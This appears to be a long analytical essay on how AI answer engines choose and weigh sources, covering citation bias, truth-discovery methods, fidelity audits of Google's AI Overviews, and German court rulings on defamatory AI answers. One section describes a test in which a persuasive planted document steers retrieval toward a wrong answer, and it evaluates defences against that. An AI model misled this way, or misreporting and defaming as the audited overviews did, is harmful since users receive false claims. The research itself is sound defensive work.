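A platform that defers to a list of trusted sources can silence someone who is right. In April 2020, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that content contradicting the WHO's recommendations would break the site's rules. Read literally, this could have barred a video in which an aerosol scientist explained that COVID-19 was airborne. The WHO's honest error about airborne spread would then have been harder to correct, because people who knew better would have had fewer ways to say so.

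Local people can also notice a problem before any official admits it. After Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River in 2014, residents complained about its colour and smell, while officials insisted it was safe. In September 2015, an engineering team led by Marc Edwards reported high levels of lead in the tap water. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then used hospital records to show that more children had high levels of lead in their blood than before. State officials disputed her results but accepted them about a week later. For more than a year, an assistant restricted to government websites would have told parents that the water was safe.

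The water's bad smell didn't prove that it contained lead, so an assistant couldn't simply have believed the residents. It could have reported their complaints and the official denial, then given much more weight to the water samples and blood tests once those existed. Edwards and Hanna-Attisha had no official power over the water supply, but they were competent to make these measurements, and others could check their results. A list of sources would need to consider competence as well as official standing to include such people.

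Models can favour some outlets without being given a list of them. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested which news articles models cite, using 2024 articles labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. The models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than conventional retrieval systems did. Controlled experiments traced this to the outlets' names, not to left-leaning content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name, but struggled to do so from an article's text.

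*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models asked to use ten selected outlets. Among those ten, ChatGPT and Claude favoured the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News, the New York Post or the Washington Examiner. But 24.9% of ChatGPT's citations and 62.5% of Claude's were to other sources. The bias was less clear in Gemini, which took 99.4% of its citations from outside the selection.

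Unequal citation isn't necessarily unfair, because an assistant should cite outlets that check their facts more carefully more often, whatever their politics. Dai and colleagues compared the models with systems that match words or meaning, but those systems can't judge accuracy either. If a model chooses an outlet because of its name, it may pass over an accurate report in a right-leaning newspaper for a weaker one in a left-leaning newspaper. A fairer test would compare how often each outlet's reports on a subject were right.

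Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favour newspapers with larger circulations, which puts small publishers at a further disadvantage. If a village council votes to close a school, the best account may come from a local paper whose reporter was in the room. A list based on reputation might leave that paper out because nobody has rated it. The Admiralty code grades unknown sources separately from unreliable ones. An assistant could likewise treat an unrated paper as unknown and look for the council's minutes, instead of ranking the paper with websites that have a record of publishing false stories.

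The problem is worse in some languages. In the collection studied by Li and colleagues, state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those come from controlled outlets, which therefore account for about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. For Belarusian, the controlled share is about 5% of all pages. A list of trusted sources compiled mainly by English speakers could leave a Uyghur speaker with few sources in their own language, but an assistant without a list could draw heavily on state media. Searching in several languages and translating the results would help, although foreign journalists may know less about what happened in a particular town.

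Some good sources block web crawlers. Among the state media pages in English web crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise happened because independent publishers barred crawlers, which cut their number of pages several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly kept theirs available. These percentages use the 2025 classifications for every year, but with the 2022 ones the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of all English pages, but the trend means that an assistant which treats every available page equally will draw less on broadcasters that are free to contradict their governments.

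Gatekeeping would continue without lists, because retrieval software still has to leave out most pages, and the experiments on outlets' names show that models favor some outlets among the pages that remain. A published list at least lets an excluded newspaper see that it is missing and argue for inclusion with evidence, such as past reports that proved correct. An outlet that a model ignores for unrecorded reasons may never learn that it has grounds to object.

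Opening the list to everyone would also cause errors. Suppose 1,000 web pages contradict a health agency and 20 of them are right. An assistant that believes them all will be wrong 980 times, while one that ignores them all will miss 20 important corrections. An assistant can find more of those 20 without requiring critics to hold an official post. It can look for measurements that others can repeat, such as Flint's water samples, and for critics with the right expertise, such as the aerosol scientists.

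## Ways to build source ranking into an answer engine

Engineers who want software to rank better sources higher have to choose something it can measure. They have used the links between pages, people's ratings of websites, each site's record of correct facts, and a language model's assessment of a statement. Each has some connection with reliability, but each can also rank a drug regulator's register below articles that give the wrong approval date.

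### Counting links

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes the method on which Google built its original search engine. It compares the score of a page to the behaviour of an imaginary person who surfs the web at random. On each page the surfer usually follows one of the links, chosen by chance, but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If the surfer jumps 15% of the time, the score of a page p is

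score(p) = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × the sum of score(q) / links(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on page q. A link therefore adds more to p's score if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

In a hypothetical web of three pages, a news article links to a health portal and the drug register, the portal links back to the article, and the register links to the portal. A program starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. The portal ends with 40%, the article with 39% and the register with 21%. If the portal and the article both give the wrong approval date, the two highest-ranked pages are wrong.

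"The PageRank Citation Ranking" presents PageRank as a measure of the "human interest and attention" that pages receive, which is different from accuracy. Few people link to a regulator's register, while thousands may link to an entertaining mistake. A link counts the same whether the person linking is mocking the page or recommending it. People can also set up websites just to link them to one another.

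### Asking people to rate pages

Google also pays people to judge its results, about 16,000 of them according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google uses the combined ratings to test and train its ranking systems, but no single rating moves a page up or down. According to Google, a rater often compares the current system's results for a search with those from a proposed version.

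In its manual for raters, Google (2025) asks them to find out who is responsible for a website and who created the content, and to research the reputation of both. Raters also consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. For example, a health site run by a medical institution and written by doctors would rate highly. The September 2025 edition added examples for AI Overviews, as Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports. In November 2026, Google opened a website with information about its ranking systems, notices of changes and ways to give feedback, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback*.

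The raters' criteria are much closer than a count of links to what a fact-checker looks for. A rater comparing two lists of results for the drug question would probably prefer the one with the register first, and a ranking system could learn from many such choices that regulators' pages suit questions about approvals. But a rater who isn't a pharmacist can judge a page's reputation more easily than its claims, so a false statement on a respected site may get a good rating.

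### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Truth-discovery algorithms grade sources by the answers they give. An algorithm needs the right answers to grade the sources, and needs the grades to work out which answers are right, so it starts with a guess and then improves both estimates in turn. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the early approach to resolving conflicts between sources.

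Suppose a program compares the approval dates that a register, a news site and a blog give for five drugs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each drug has only two possible dates.

| Drug | Register | News site | Blog | Winner in round one | Winner in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 January | 4 January | 6 January | 4 January | 4 January |
| B | 9 February | 11 February | 9 February | 9 February | 9 February |
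| C | 20 February | 20 February | 21 February | 20 February | 20 February |
| D | 2 March | 5 March | 2 March | 2 March | 2 March |
| E | 12 March | 15 March | 15 March | 15 March | 12 March |

In round one, every source has one vote, so the program picks the majority date each time. It then counts how many of these dates each source matches. The register matches four out of five, and the news site and the blog match three each.

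In round two, the program uses these grades as odds. A source that is right four times out of five favours its date by 4 to 1, and one that is right three times out of five favours its date by 3 to 2, or 1.5 to 1. For drug E, the news site and the blog together favour 15 March by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. The register favours 12 March by 4 to 1, so 12 March now wins with a probability of 64%. The other winners stay the same. When the program grades the sources again, the register gets five out of five and the others get two each. (A practical program would avoid perfect grades, since they would make a source impossible to overrule.)

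The register won, although nobody told the program that it was official, because its dates agreed with the news site's on some drugs and with the blog's on others. This method works only if the three sources are independent.

### Adding copy detection

If the blog copies all five dates from the news site, the two sites outvote the register on drugs B, D and E. Because the program counts the copied dates as evidence of accuracy, after round one it gives both sites a perfect grade and the register two out of five. Further rounds only reinforce this result.

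Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, because a date can be wrong in many ways and independent sites will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each site gets 20% of its dates wrong, and a wrong date is equally likely to be any of ten nearby days. Two independent sites show the same wrong date with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%. If one copies the other, the probability is 20%, so a single shared mistake favours copying by 50 to 1. The probability that both show the correct date is 80% if one copies the other and 64% if they are independent, so a shared correct date favours copying by only 1.25 to 1.

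The program has to identify which dates are mistakes, which is difficult. In this example it treats all five shared dates as correct, so they favour copying by only about 3 to 1 (1.25^5). Even if it ignored the blog on that evidence, the register and the news site would be tied on drugs B, D and E.

Engineers can solve this by supplying a small set of hand-checked answers, which can help more than thousands of extra web pages. If they supply the signed approval letters for drugs B and D, the program can detect that the two sites share two mistakes. These favour copying by 50 × 50, or 2,500 to 1, so the program drops the blog. The register was right both times the news site was wrong, so the program chooses the register's date for drug E.

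Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google argued in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) that a source should earn trust by containing few false facts, rather than through links, which they considered an external sign of quality. Their software extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and used them to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

Software often misreads pages. If a page gives one date for a drug's approval and another for its launch, a program may record the launch date as the approval date, and that mistake would unfairly lower the page's trust level. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the software's errors separately from errors on the page. Their method recovered the correct trust levels in artificial data, and a manual check of some of the real results supported it.

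Such a score depends on which facts the software can extract and compare. A health website could earn a high score for listing hospital addresses correctly while recommending a useless treatment. The software also has little to compare when a page is new or is the only one on its subject.

### Lists and ratings of websites

Engineers can avoid these calculations by using ratings that people have already made. The simplest method is a list of sites to allow or block. Anyone can inspect a list, and blocking a known propaganda site works immediately. But a list can't help with a site that nobody has rated, and it treats every claim on a site alike.

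In 2025, Ge, Wu and colleagues tested whether ratings help models when sources conflict (*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*). They turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims, which make up the CONFACT dataset. Human reviewers confirmed a conflict in 287 of them.

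In one example, the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency repeated a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to sue. The researchers took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which considers Mehr untrustworthy.

They used the ratings in three ways. Filtering removed low-rated sites before the model saw them. Weighting added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so that passages from more credible sites ranked higher. The third method left the selection unchanged and gave the model a description of each source beside its passage. The table shows the percentage of the 611 claims that three open models judged correctly, using the human ratings.

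| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source information | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Low-rated sites filtered out | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Credibility added to the ranking | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Source descriptions beside the passages | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Majority vote among passages | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 |

Majority voting looks good here only because most of the claims are false, so answering no every time would score 79.5%. On macro F1, which gives equal weight to true and false claims, majority voting scored about 46 out of 100, compared with 68 to 73 for source descriptions.

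Source descriptions raised the accuracy of direct answers slightly, by 0.7 to 2.8 points across both sets of claims. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in macro F1 for Llama, but none of their comparisons that change only the source information has a gain that large. Filtering made almost no difference, and weighting made results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible site doesn't always have the most relevant evidence. For example, a reputable newspaper's profile of Pogba could displace the only page with his denial.

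Many sites had no human rating, so the researchers also had one model search for each unrated site's history and write a description, which another model turned into a score. Filtering with these estimated ratings lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.6 points on the 287 claims. Giving the model the descriptions alongside the passages instead raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. If a description is mistaken, the model can still use a convincing passage, as long as a filter hasn't removed the page. This is a good reason to give a model information about sources and to block only sites with a well-established record of deception.

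CoVer, a later method from Zhang and colleagues, did much better on the same claims without relying on site ratings. It has a model decide whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim. The model also gives each piece four scores from 0 to 1, for how directly it addresses the claim, how well the names, dates and numbers match, how reliable the source seems, and how much factual content it has. CoVer averages the four scores, adds up the averages for each side, and checks whether the evidence on the higher-scoring side settles the claim.

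With GPT-4o, CoVer correctly judged 89.4% of the 611 claims and 88.4% of the 287, while the method with source descriptions scored 80.8% and 75.9%. CoVer answers "refuted" when in doubt, which helps on a dataset of mostly false claims, but it also did better when true and false claims counted equally. Removing the structured information about each item, including its source, left the CONFACT results unchanged. The model may still have recognised some publishers from the text, but most of the improvement probably came from reading the evidence more carefully.

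CoVer still does not account for copying. If ten copied articles score 0.5 each, their total of 5 outweighs a register with a perfect score of 1.

### Scoring each statement

A page can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score statements instead of whole pages. Their system breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model rates how believable each one is from 0 to 10. The system combines this with the statement's relevance to the question:

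reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It then links the best statements into chains, because the test questions take several facts to answer. One question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use as a mascot after a handshake deal. The answer is Donald Duck, but in a planted document the deal is for Mickey Mouse.

The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. They then added a document, written by a language model, that convincingly supported a wrong answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small model, gave exactly the right answer.

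| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one planted document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Low-scoring documents excluded, estimated scores | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

The ideal scores were fixed at 10 for Wikipedia and 1 for planted documents, so they marked in advance which documents to distrust. No answer engine has that information about the live web. Results with the ideal scores show how well the rest of the system could work if somebody solved credibility judgment. The estimated scores are the fairer test. With them, ReliableRAG beat excluding suspicious documents by 1.7 points on HotPotQA and by 4 to 6.5 points on the other datasets.

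Most of the gap between ideal and estimated scores comes from the rating model's limited ability to recognise false statements. Given a random Wikipedia document and a random planted one, it would rank the Wikipedia document higher about 86% of the time. For single statements, the figure was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this drop is harmless because planted documents also contain true statements that deserve high scores. In a simplified version of the system, replacing the default rating model with the stronger Qwen3.5-35B raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

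The rating model scores each statement using what it learned in training and ignores who published it. This can work for facts about cartoon characters, but two conflicting approval dates for a new drug would get similar scores. The model might even give a low score to a correct report of something surprising, such as the sudden withdrawal of a popular medicine.

### Supplying evidence that people have already checked

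Developers can also build a small collection of trusted documents and have the model search that instead of the web. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's rating or answer that they didn't have enough information, and compared them on 6,137 claims.

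The score was macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with all six ratings counting equally. Standard models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with search and rarely cited a page.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving models the most relevant summaries from a database of more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles raised their scores by 233% on average. The best combination scored 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The paper concludes that better evidence matters more than smarter models.

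The design strongly favours that conclusion. The correct answer was PolitiFact's verdict, and every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim it covered. The article about the exact claim was among the top three summaries 96% of the time, so a model usually only had to recognise the matching summary and copy its verdict. The large percentage gain also reflects low starting scores.

The summaries raised GPT-4o's score by 0.16 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.24 when the models already had web search. These gains are a better guide to what curation might add to an answer engine, but they still come partly from copying verdicts. A stricter test would remove the article about each claim and check whether PolitiFact's other articles still helped, because an assistant often has to answer questions that no fact-checker has examined. All 15 models are now old, and newer ones may search much better.

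The study shows that models will use a good source when they get one, but that ordinary search often failed to provide it. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers. For a narrow subject with a stable set of good sources, such as drug approvals, a developer could reasonably build a collection from regulators' records. Someone would have to keep it up to date, and it wouldn't cover most of what people ask.

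### Authority, provenance and change

Most of these methods score a page or a site, but authority depends on the claim. Pogba himself was the best source on whether he had quit the French team, and the BBC's general reputation mattered mainly as a reason to believe it had reported his denial accurately. A truth-discovery program could grade each site by subject, but a site with 1,000 checked facts on 100 subjects would have only ten per subject, too few for a reliable grade.

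Engineers could instead write rules that match types of claims to sources, such as regulators for drug approvals and courts for verdicts. This would work well for official acts, where it is usually clear who keeps the record, but it wouldn't settle whether a restaurant is good. The program would also have to identify each claim's type, and some claims mix types. For example, "the regulator approved the drug as safe" combines an official act with a medical judgement.

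Provenance is harder to capture because a rating describes only the site where a claim appears. A drug company's boast therefore gains credibility when a respected newspaper prints it, and the toaster hoax gained credibility this way when a Scottish government website repeated it. Copy detection can show that one site regularly copies another, but it needs a history of shared mistakes. Two sites that have never copied before can still repeat the same press release. Training a model to discount repeated text helps with exact copies but doesn't reveal where a claim began. Following links and quotations back can reveal the origin, but many pages give no source.

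Sites also change after earning trust. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 Google added "expired domain abuse" and "site reputation abuse" to the manual for its raters. In the first, someone buys a lapsed web address to exploit the previous owner's reputation. In the second, a respected site carries poor material from an outside company seeking to benefit from the site's ranking. A list of trusted sites that records only addresses would still include both.

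Scores based on past accuracy change slowly. Suppose a site was right about 980 of its first 1,000 facts, and a new owner then publishes 50 false ones. Its record is still 980 out of 1,050, or 93%. If the program counts only the latest 100 facts, the score falls to about 49%, but it will also vary much more by chance. Even that shorter record would not show a change to a single page. When the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, most of the other facts on its website stayed the same, so the site's score would hardly have changed.

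## What deployed answer engines cite and how accurately they report it

Companies seldom reveal how their answer engines rank sources, but outsiders can record which pages an engine cites and check whether those pages support the answer. Xu and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026. They found that the cited sites were more credible, on average, than those on the first page of ordinary results, but that about one claim in nine had no support in the cited pages.

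Every day from 13 March to 21 April, the study's software collected trending US searches in 19 categories, such as health and sport. It typed each search into Google in a fresh browser, then saved any AI Overview, the pages it cited and the first page of results. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview, which typically cited eight pages.

Whether an overview appeared depended on the wording and topic of the search. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest. They appeared for 26.6% of health searches and 7.5% of political ones. All the searches came from one location in Virginia, and about half were about sport. The results therefore describe popular American searches better than specialised ones, such as a question about a drug's approval date.

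### How credible the cited sites are

Xu and colleagues scored websites with PC1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings of news sites by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Most pages take their site's score, so a careful article and a careless one in the same newspaper get the same score.

Pages cited in overviews had an average score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the first page of results. The overviews had the higher average in all 19 categories, although the difference could be due to chance in three categories with few scored pages. Cited pages from sites that didn't appear on the first page of results scored slightly higher (0.758) than the other cited pages (0.724).

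The result reverses for the top link or the top three links alone, where ordinary results are more credible. People mostly click near the top of the page, so the whole-page average makes ordinary search look worse than it is for many users.

Social and video platforms, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 14.2% of the pages cited in overviews but more than 40% of the first-page links, which probably explains much of the difference in credibility. When Xu and colleagues counted only sites that also had a score in a second set of ratings, both averages rose above 0.8 and the gap on PC1 shrank from 0.122 to 0.008. A third measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. Google's overviews therefore seem to be better at avoiding social media than at choosing between publishers. Even so, they cited YouTube most often (5.5% of citations),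 followed by Wikipedia (4.4%).

PC1 also had no score for 39.6% of the cited pages and 51.4% of the first-page links, mainly from social platforms and companies' own websites. Because it measures a site's general reputation, it can't show whether Google would choose a regulator's register over ten news stories that give a different date.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that overviews cited less credible sources than traditional search did. They used categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, and Xu and colleagues fairly object that such categories can put a rigorous newspaper and a partisan one in the same class. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the overviews still did better, at 0.696 against 0.590, when Xu and colleagues scored their own data with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The results more likely differ because Aral and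 colleagues used a fixed set of test questions and collected their answers earlier, and Google may have changed its system in between.

The pages Google cites also change a lot from day to day. When the same search produced overviews on two different dates, on average only about 16% of all the pages cited appeared in both overviews. Some of this change is reasonable because news about trending topics moves quickly. But someone who repeats a question may get an answer drawn mostly from different pages, which makes any source weighting hard to check from a single answer.

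### What other answer engines cite

Chen and colleagues also found that social media makes up a smaller share of AI systems' citations than of Google's ordinary results. They put 300 questions about consumer electronics to four AI systems and sorted the cited sites into companies' own sites, independent media and reviewers, and social platforms. Social platforms made up 34% of Google's results, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Independent media made up 41% of Google's results, 57% of GPT-4o's citations and 65% of Claude's.

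The mix of sources the AI systems cited depended on what the user wanted. For questions that compared products, independent media made up 59% to 86% of citations. For questions about buying a particular product, companies' own sites made up 52% to 68%. This makes sense because Apple is the best source on the price of its own headphones but not on whether they are better than a rival's. The systems may have partly learned to match sources to claims, though the pattern could also arise because shops' pages contain more of the words that buyers use.

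The AI systems cited newer pages too. In a separate set of questions about cars, the median age of the pages was 148 to 217 days for three AI systems and 493 days for Google. The researchers' software could not find a date for many pages, so the exact ages are uncertain. A preference for newer pages is useful for car reviews, but it could hurt an answer about a drug approved in 2015, because the original register entry would be older than most articles about the drug.

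In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded cited pages in more detail. They put 100 questions to Google, three AI search tools and eight language models with web search, and collected 3,996 sources. They scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clear layout, and the accountability or reputation of the author, owner and website.

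GPT-5's sources had the highest overall score and ranked first on six of the eight qualities, scoring especially well on the authority of the website and author. Gensee, an AI search tool, came third because its pages were highly relevant, but it scored less well on authority. An engine that selects pages mainly for how well they answer a question may therefore give too little weight to who wrote them. Perplexity Sonar Pro had the lowest neutrality score, 3.62, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5.

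These rankings deserve some caution. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, which makes the third-ranked tool. A language model did most of the grading, and its scores differed from those of human graders by an average of 0.91 points on freshness and 0.56 on relevance. The researchers measured these differences on the same 45 pages they had used to tune the grader, so the differences may be larger on new pages. The systems are also at least about a year old.

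SourceBench's grading would not always favour a primary source. A top mark for author accountability requires a named author with credentials, and a top mark for accuracy requires citations. A register entry that contains only a drug's name and approval date has neither, while a health blogger's article about the approval may have both. The register could make up some of the difference on ownership and reputation, but a high overall score doesn't mean that an engine finds the original record.

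### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Claim fidelity is whether the cited page supports a statement in an answer, which is different from whether the statement is true. The drug register gives 12 March, so an overview that cites it for 15 March misreports it. An overview that cites one of the ten articles for that date reports its source faithfully, though the date may still be wrong.

Xu and colleagues measured fidelity by having a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link next to the sentence led to a different page. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims.

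| Result | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Omitted: no cited page mentions it | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |
| Contradicted: a cited page says otherwise | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
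| Disputed: the cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 1.4% |

The last three groups count as unsupported and make up 11.0% of claims. The average overview contained about 13 claims, of which one or two were unsupported. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of overviews, and fewer than half were supported in 2.7%.

The disputed claims are the clearest cases of conflicting sources. For *Good Grief*, the Hollywood Reporter gave the release year as 2023 and Netflix gave 2024, and the overview used Netflix's date. Both dates were defensible, because the film opened in a few cinemas at the end of December 2023 and on Netflix a week later. The overview needed to explain that the two dates refer to different releases. Neither counting sources nor ranking Netflix above a magazine would have resolved the conflict.

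### How far measurement error could change the result

The researchers didn't collect the text of pages on social and video platforms such as YouTube, so some claims they counted as unsupported may have had support there. More than half of the unsupported claims (5,658 of 10,816) were omitted or contradicted claims in overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, since an overview that cites one video usually cites several ordinary pages too.

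Live information was also a problem because an overview might correctly give the noon temperature, but the weather page could show a different one by the time the software saved it. This was the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed. Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a minimum, but correcting for live information could lower it slightly further.

Other errors may have made the overviews look better than they were. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with only two, both of which were too favorable to the overview. The software also missed about 17% of the factual claims in a sample of overviews. The true share of unsupported claims is probably between 5% and 11% for the kinds of searches in the study, but these errors make that range uncertain.

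Health had the highest fidelity of any category, at 94.8%, which is encouraging because wrong answers about health can be especially harmful. But the figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches, and people ask about many conditions that never trend. Xu and colleagues also cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy that found inconsistencies between overviews and their sources.

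Earlier tests of other systems produced much worse results. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from their sources. It used older models and different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Google's overviews may do better partly because Google designed them to summarise retrieved pages.

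### Why better sources would not be enough

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources answer engines cited was largely independent of how accurately the engines reported them. Source weighting affects which pages the model reads and how much it trusts them, but many reporting errors arise later, when the model writes the answer.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an engine's sources are right about 90% of claims, the engine reports 89% of claims faithfully, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. It then gives a correct, faithfully reported claim 0.90 × 0.89, or about 80%, of the time. Better source weighting that halved the sources' errors would raise this to about 85%. Even perfect sources would raise it only to 89%. Perfect reporting of the original sources would raise it to 90%, so the engine needs both improvements. (The calculation counts every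 unfaithful claim as an error, which is too harsh, because a model may add a true fact from memory.)

An engine could misreport its sources less often by checking its draft against the cited pages before it shows the answer. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison after the answers had been shown. The check would take extra time and computing power, and it would not correct errors in the pages themselves, but it would still be useful because few users open the pages to check.

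The supply of good pages could also shrink. At least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews carried advertising, so their publishers lose income when people read the overview without clicking through. A local newspaper that loses enough readers may stop sending a reporter to council meetings, and an answer engine would then have one fewer independent account to compare with the official minutes.

### The Munich ruling on Google's liability

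In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. Google's AI overview said the publisher was a scam that lured customers into subscriptions, connected it with other companies and advised people how to respond. It linked to a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publisher. The law firm's page may have been accurate, so a preference for more credible sources might not have prevented the error.

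On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) barred Google from repeating most of these statements about the publisher and a related company. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies, so the connection is an omitted claim in Xu and colleagues' terms.

German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for a linked page only after someone has told it about an obvious legal violation, because it can't check the whole web in advance. Google argued that its overviews deserved similar protection, since users could open the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and considered the overview Google's own statement, because Google's system had evaluated the pages, combined them and written a new answer. Google could at least compare that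 answer with its source pages. If Google weren't liable, the publisher might also have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites hadn't made the accusation.

Google also pointed to complaints on customer review sites, which may be the source of some of the overview's statements, such as the claim that the publisher didn't answer letters. The court held that individual reviews by unknown users didn't establish that the statements were true, and that Google hadn't shown that it had checked them. This part of the ruling depends on a German rule that makes the speaker prove a damaging factual claim, so it isn't a general rule about sources. But it gives Google a reason to attribute complaints to reviewers instead of repeating them as facts.

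*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), a Deutsche Welle report that draws on four news agencies, gives the date of the ruling as Friday 12 June, but the judgment is dated 28 May. The court may have publicised its decision two weeks later, which would explain the difference. An assistant that chose the date given by the most news stories could easily answer 12 June, even though the correct date is at the top of the judgment.

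The Munich decision is an interim injunction, which gives temporary protection before any full trial. According to Connor, it was not yet final in June and Google planned to appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled on it.

Another German court has since followed its reasoning. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor and former professor. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, had linked his name to a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that all involved a different former professor. The doctor reported the mistake to Google on the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. On 24 September 2026, a regional court in Aachen barred Google from repeating the statements. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

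A simple comparison with the cited pages might have missed this mistake, since those pages may well have described a real suspension and a real conviction. The check must also confirm that the page and the answer are about the same person. Xu and colleagues similarly told their model to mark a claim as contradicted if it attached the right facts to the wrong thing.

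## Four rules for answering when sources conflict

An answer engine that reports every page accurately still has to decide what to write when two pages disagree. It could follow any of four rules.

1. Authority first: find the source with the competence, access or office to settle the claim, and give its answer whatever the other pages contain.
2. Majority: count each retrieved page once, and give the answer that most pages give.
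3. Weighing by competence and independence: treat pages that share an origin as one source unless they checked the claim themselves. Give each source more weight the better placed it is to know this particular claim and the less it gains from one answer. Then give the answer with the most weight behind it.
4. Reporting the disagreement: give every answer that has significant support, name the source of each, and don't choose between them.

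The table applies these rules to the drug register, Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest, the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism, and two new cases. In one, a missile hits a monastery, and the government that fired it blames its enemy. In the other, a shopper wants to know whether a vacuum cleaner lasts.

| Question | Authority first | Majority | Weighing | Reporting the disagreement |
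|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the regulator approve the drug? | 12 March (the register) | 15 March (ten articles) | 12 March, unless several articles have separate origins | Both dates |
| Who won the hot-dog contest? | No answer, since no organiser published results | Germain | Only Germain's own page reports a result | Germain, since no page disagreed |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Studies haven't ruled it out (the CDC) | Probably no | No, because large studies found no link | The CDC and its critics disagree |
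| Who fired the missile? | The enemy (the attacker's government) | Whichever side's version fills more pages | The side that the debris and satellite images point to | Each government blames the other |
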